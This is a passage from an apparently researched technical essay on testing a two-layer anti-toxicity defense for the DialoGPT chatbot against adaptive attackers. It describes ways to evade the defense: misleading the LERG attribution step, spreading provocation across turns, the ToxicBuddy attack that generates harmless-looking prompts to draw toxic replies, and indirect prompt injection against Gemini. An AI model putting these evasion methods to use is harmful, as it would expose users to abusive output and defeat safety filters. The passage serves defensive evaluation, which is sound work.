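The L2 step is more exposed, because the attacker writes the text that LERG scores. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that changing a few words can mislead LIME, which one version of LERG resembles. It is an open question whether LERG can be misled in the same way. DialoGPT and LERG are both public, so an attacker could test changes on a private copy.

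Without misleading LERG, an attacker may be able to get past the defense by spreading the provocation over several words, like "lazy" and "useless" in the earlier example, or over earlier turns of the conversation.

The defender can respond by masking several words at once and by using LERG to score earlier turns too. Masking more words removes more of what the user wrote, and scoring earlier turns takes a lot of computation. Ten turns of 20 tokens make 200 tokens, and at 1,000 samples per token LERG_S would need 400,000 runs of the chatbot for one flagged reply.

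A different scoring method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, worked with systems that classify many random subsets of a text's words and take a majority vote. An attacker might change some words to flip the vote while keeping the scores of those words low, so that the explanation looks innocent. To prevent this, Wang and Jia score each word by how often the subsets that contain it vote for the winning label:

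score(xᵢ) = (1/d) × P(a subset votes for the label, given that it contains xᵢ)

If an attacker flips the vote by changing only a few words, the method provably puts changed words among the highest-scoring ones.

One could adapt this to toxicity triggers by giving the chatbot random subsets of the user's message and running the gate on each reply. For example, a message with the four words "brother", "burned", "toast" and "again" has six subsets of two words. If the gate flags the reply whenever "burned" is present, all three subsets with "burned" lead to a flag, so its score is ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Each of the other words shares only one of its three subsets with "burned" and scores ¼ × ⅓ ≈ 0.08. The four scores add up to 0.5, the share of the six subsets that the gate flagged.

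This would trace toxicity directly to the user's words, without L1 tokens. But such systems can use more than 1,000 subsets, and the chatbot would have to write a complete reply for each one. The guarantee also covers only an attacker who changes a few words of an existing text. It doesn't help when someone writes a provocative message from scratch and makes every word part of the attack.

### Masking the cause

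Masking works only if the chatbot answers politely once the responsible words are gone. But the rest of the message may still be provocative, and removing a word can make it more so, for instance when the word softened or negated what followed. An attacker who can predict which word the defense will mask could write a message that exploits this.

Repeated masking can deal with any remaining provocation, but against an adaptive attacker it would be safer to limit the number of redrafts and then send a canned reply. With one masked redraft, the worst case from the earlier calculation would stay at 58%, compared with 73% for two. The attacker could then force a change of subject at will, but that does much less harm than an insult.

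### Harmless-looking questions

The nearest evidence on a more determined attacker comes from ToxicBuddy, an attack that Si and colleagues built. They collected non-toxic 4chan posts that had drawn toxic replies from another chatbot, trained GPT-2 to write similar messages, and sent 3,000 of these messages to DialoGPT. To strengthen the attack, they also tried training GPT-2 only on the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies and, separately, starting each message with a phrase common in successful posts.

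The table shows how often a non-toxic message got a toxic reply, according to Perspective API. The filter is a ParlAI classifier that replaces unsafe text.

| Version of the attack | No defense | With the safety filter | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 8.27% | 2.93% | 65% |
| Trained on the most effective groups of posts | 10.43% | 2.90% | 72% |
| Started with common phrases | 10.70% | 3.83% | 64% |

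For comparison, messages that people wrote to goad chatbots drew toxic replies only 1.69% of the time. A check on the user's messages wouldn't stop ToxicBuddy, because a toxicity classifier classifies its messages as harmless. The filter stopped roughly two thirds of the toxic replies, but Si and colleagues report that it also made the chatbot considerably less useful, since people who sent harmless messages didn't get proper answers.

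Si and colleagues didn't test the two-layer defense, so its success rate against these messages is unknown. Toxic-bert would probably flag many of the replies, because it closely agrees with Perspective API. The attribution steps might do worse. None of DialoGPT's replies contained an entry from a public list of offensive words, so the L1 token would usually be an ordinary word. In a short question about a sensitive subject, LERG may trace that word back to the subject, and the defense would then mask the subject.

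The same study suggests that the 2022 attacks were fairly weak. When Si and colleagues adapted UAT-LM to single messages, it drew toxic replies to non-toxic messages 2.00% of the time, compared with 8.27% for basic ToxicBuddy. The comparison favors ToxicBuddy because UAT-LM wasn't designed to keep its messages non-toxic.

ToxicBuddy isn't an adaptive attack either, because Si and colleagues built it before they added the filter. An attacker who trained GPT-2 on messages that got past the filter might do better than 2.9% to 3.8%.

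### How much do fixed attacks overstate a defense?

Developers have measured this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an assistant reads for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts, built to attack Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

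The researchers then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. With 2,160 queries in each case, their best method succeeded 53.6% of the time when the assistant was reading email and 94.6% when it was reading a calendar. The fixed test and this search used different scenarios, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap between their results. Still, Shi and colleagues write that the fixed test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

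They also tested eight defenses for Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defended model gave the attack's search confusing feedback. The two-layer defense could cause the same problem, since its repeated drafts may depend partly on chance. A failed search would then be weak evidence of safety, so it makes sense to run both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the more successful one.

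One of the eight defenses was a perplexity filter, which an operator might use against gibberish triggers. The researchers set it to flag 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Combining defenses worked much better. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, the researchers caution that the warning may suit their simple test scenarios too well.

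*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing defenses and recorded the most successful attack on each. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The average gap across this model and a second one was 15.8 percentage points. But the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that they call vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

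He and colleagues argue that these defenses fail because they check whether a text resembles known attacks, and an attacker can reword the text. A toxicity gate has a similar weakness. Their own defense trains the assistant to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. This check is hard to apply to toxicity triggers, because the user's message may itself be the attack.

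The percentages don't carry over either, since making a chatbot insult someone is a different task from making an assistant leak a passport number. Adapted attacks on Token Highlighter and MINE also did better than the original ones, some slightly and some by a lot. They would probably do better against the two-layer defense as well.

### A fair test

A test of the defense should assume the attacker knows everything about it except the random choices made during decoding. That includes the gate and its threshold, the version of LERG, how masking changes the text, and the maximum number of drafts. This is similar to the rule used by He et al., under which only secret credentials stay hidden. The test should also let the attacker send several messages in one conversation, because the L2 step ignores earlier turns.

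The test should state how many messages the attacker may send to the defended chatbot and report the success rate at several points, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 messages. This can take a lot of computing time. If the attacker sends 2,000 messages of 20 tokens, and each message triggers one round of LERG at 40,000 runs, the total is 80 million runs, or about 44 hours on a graphics card that does 500 runs per second. Sampling that needs only 2,000 runs per message would cut this to a little over two hours.

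The researchers should develop the attacks on one set of conversations and measure their success rate on another. With 400 test conversations and a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true one.

A classifier can supply the quick score the attacker needs to guide the search. For the final count, people should read each reply together with its conversation, without knowing which defense produced it. The gate can't also be used to score the replies, or the defense will score close to 100% again, as it did in 2022.

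The same attacker should run a separate search against each of these versions of the chatbot:

| Version | Reason to include it |
| --- | --- |
| No defense | Measures how strong the attack is |
| Gate, then a canned reply | Tests whether letting the chatbot try again makes it less safe |
| Gate, then a new draft from the complete message | Measures how much a second try achieves without a mask |
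| Gate, then a new draft with a random word masked | Tests whether attribution chooses better words than chance |
| Full two-layer defense | The defense itself |

For each version, the researchers should count offensive replies and canned replies separately, and have people rate how well the remaining replies answer the user. Otherwise, a defense could look strong only because the chatbot stopped responding to the message.

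As a control, the researchers should fix all the settings before the attack begins, then run the same chatbot on ordinary, harmless conversations and record how many replies the defense changes. With 10,000 replies, they could measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The conversations should include messages in African American English and messages in which people mention their identity, since the gate may make more mistakes on these. People should also compare a sample of the changed replies with the drafts they replaced, to see how often the defense made a harmless reply worse.
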